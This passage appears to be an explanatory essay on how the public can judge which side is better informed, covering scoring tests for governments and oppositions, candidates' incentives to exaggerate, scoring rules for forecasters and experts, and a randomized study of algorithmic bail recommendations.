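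The opposition's extra knowledge in the second country concerns only rejected projects, whose results nobody sees. An ignorant opposition can imitate an informed one by pretending, at random, that one rejected project in four was good. The public record then looks the same in both countries, so any test that selects the opposition where it is better informed also selects it where it is ignorant. Babichenko leaves open how much other kinds of tests can achieve when the government does not always decide as well as it can.

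### When each side knows something different

All these results assume that one side knows everything the other does. Real parties have their own experts and sources, and each usually knows something the other doesn't. A scoring test would still select one of them, but neither would be strictly better informed, so that criterion couldn't determine who ought to win.

Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2024), in *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*, study two candidates who have separate information about which policy is best and want only to be elected. Each commits to a policy, and voters choose a candidate before seeing any results. Under fairly general conditions, the voters do no better than they would by making the best use of one candidate's information and ignoring the other's.

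Voters would learn more from honest proposals, but candidates would not keep making them. Suppose the best policy is a number, voters expect it to be near zero, and each of the two candidates has a noisy measurement of it. If the policy and the measurement errors are equally uncertain, the best estimate from one measurement is half of it, and the best estimate from both is their sum divided by three. If the measurements are 2 and 1, honest candidates propose 1 and 0.5. Voters can work out the measurements from these proposals and estimate that the best policy is 1, so they elect the more extreme candidate. Both candidates therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

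### Asking for more than a choice

Choices are very coarse evidence. Babichenko notes that this difficulty disappears if both sides must also forecast the result of the government's choice. The public can then compare their squared errors, much as Kavaler and Smorodinsky compare forecasters by their predictions, and the better informed side wins the comparison. Babichenko adds that astute politicians often prefer to talk about untried alternatives.

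Forecasts for every option would also help people decide, but experts asked for them may be tempted to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Current forecasts put the chance of a profit at two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind. An expert, who is paid for improving the forecast for whichever option the company chooses, believes that solar's chance is only one third and that the wind forecast is correct. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims, falsely, that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and the expert is paid for correcting the solar forecast. To give experts a strict incentive to be honest about every option, the company must sometimes choose options it thinks are worse.

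Competition between forecasters can remove the temptation to steer the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes scoring each forecaster by how much better they did than their rivals on the chosen option. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the company towards an easily predicted option, because the rivals' scores rise too. The company can always take the best option, although forecasters have only a weak incentive to be honest about the other options. In Hudson's main results, however, all the forecasters know the same true probabilities and expect to score zero, so the company learns what they know but can't use the scores to rank them.

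Experts who make recommendations need a different kind of payment. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that good incentives amount to giving or selling experts shares in the project, and that no expert should be able to profit if the project goes badly. An opposition that hopes to replace the government often gains from the government's failures.

Researchers can also use experiments to learn about the outcomes of choices that weren't made. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who decides whether arrested people must pay cash bail. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in some of the nearly 1,900 cases, chosen at random.

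The researchers could not calculate the judge's error rate, but they could calculate how much the recommendations changed it. Random assignment means that, on average, the two groups contain the same share of people who would behave well without bail. If the judge releases more of these people without bail in one group, that group must have fewer who had to pay unnecessarily. The recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The algorithm on its own tended to do worse than the judge, though the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits for this comparison.

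The pension fund's trustees have an easier task than voters in one respect, because they can look up the market price of an investment that their consultant rejected. They could also give each consultant half the fund to manage. Babichenko notes that when both sides get a turn at deciding, comparing their results shows which is better informed and encourages both to decide well. But this works only for results that arrive while the trustees are still choosing.
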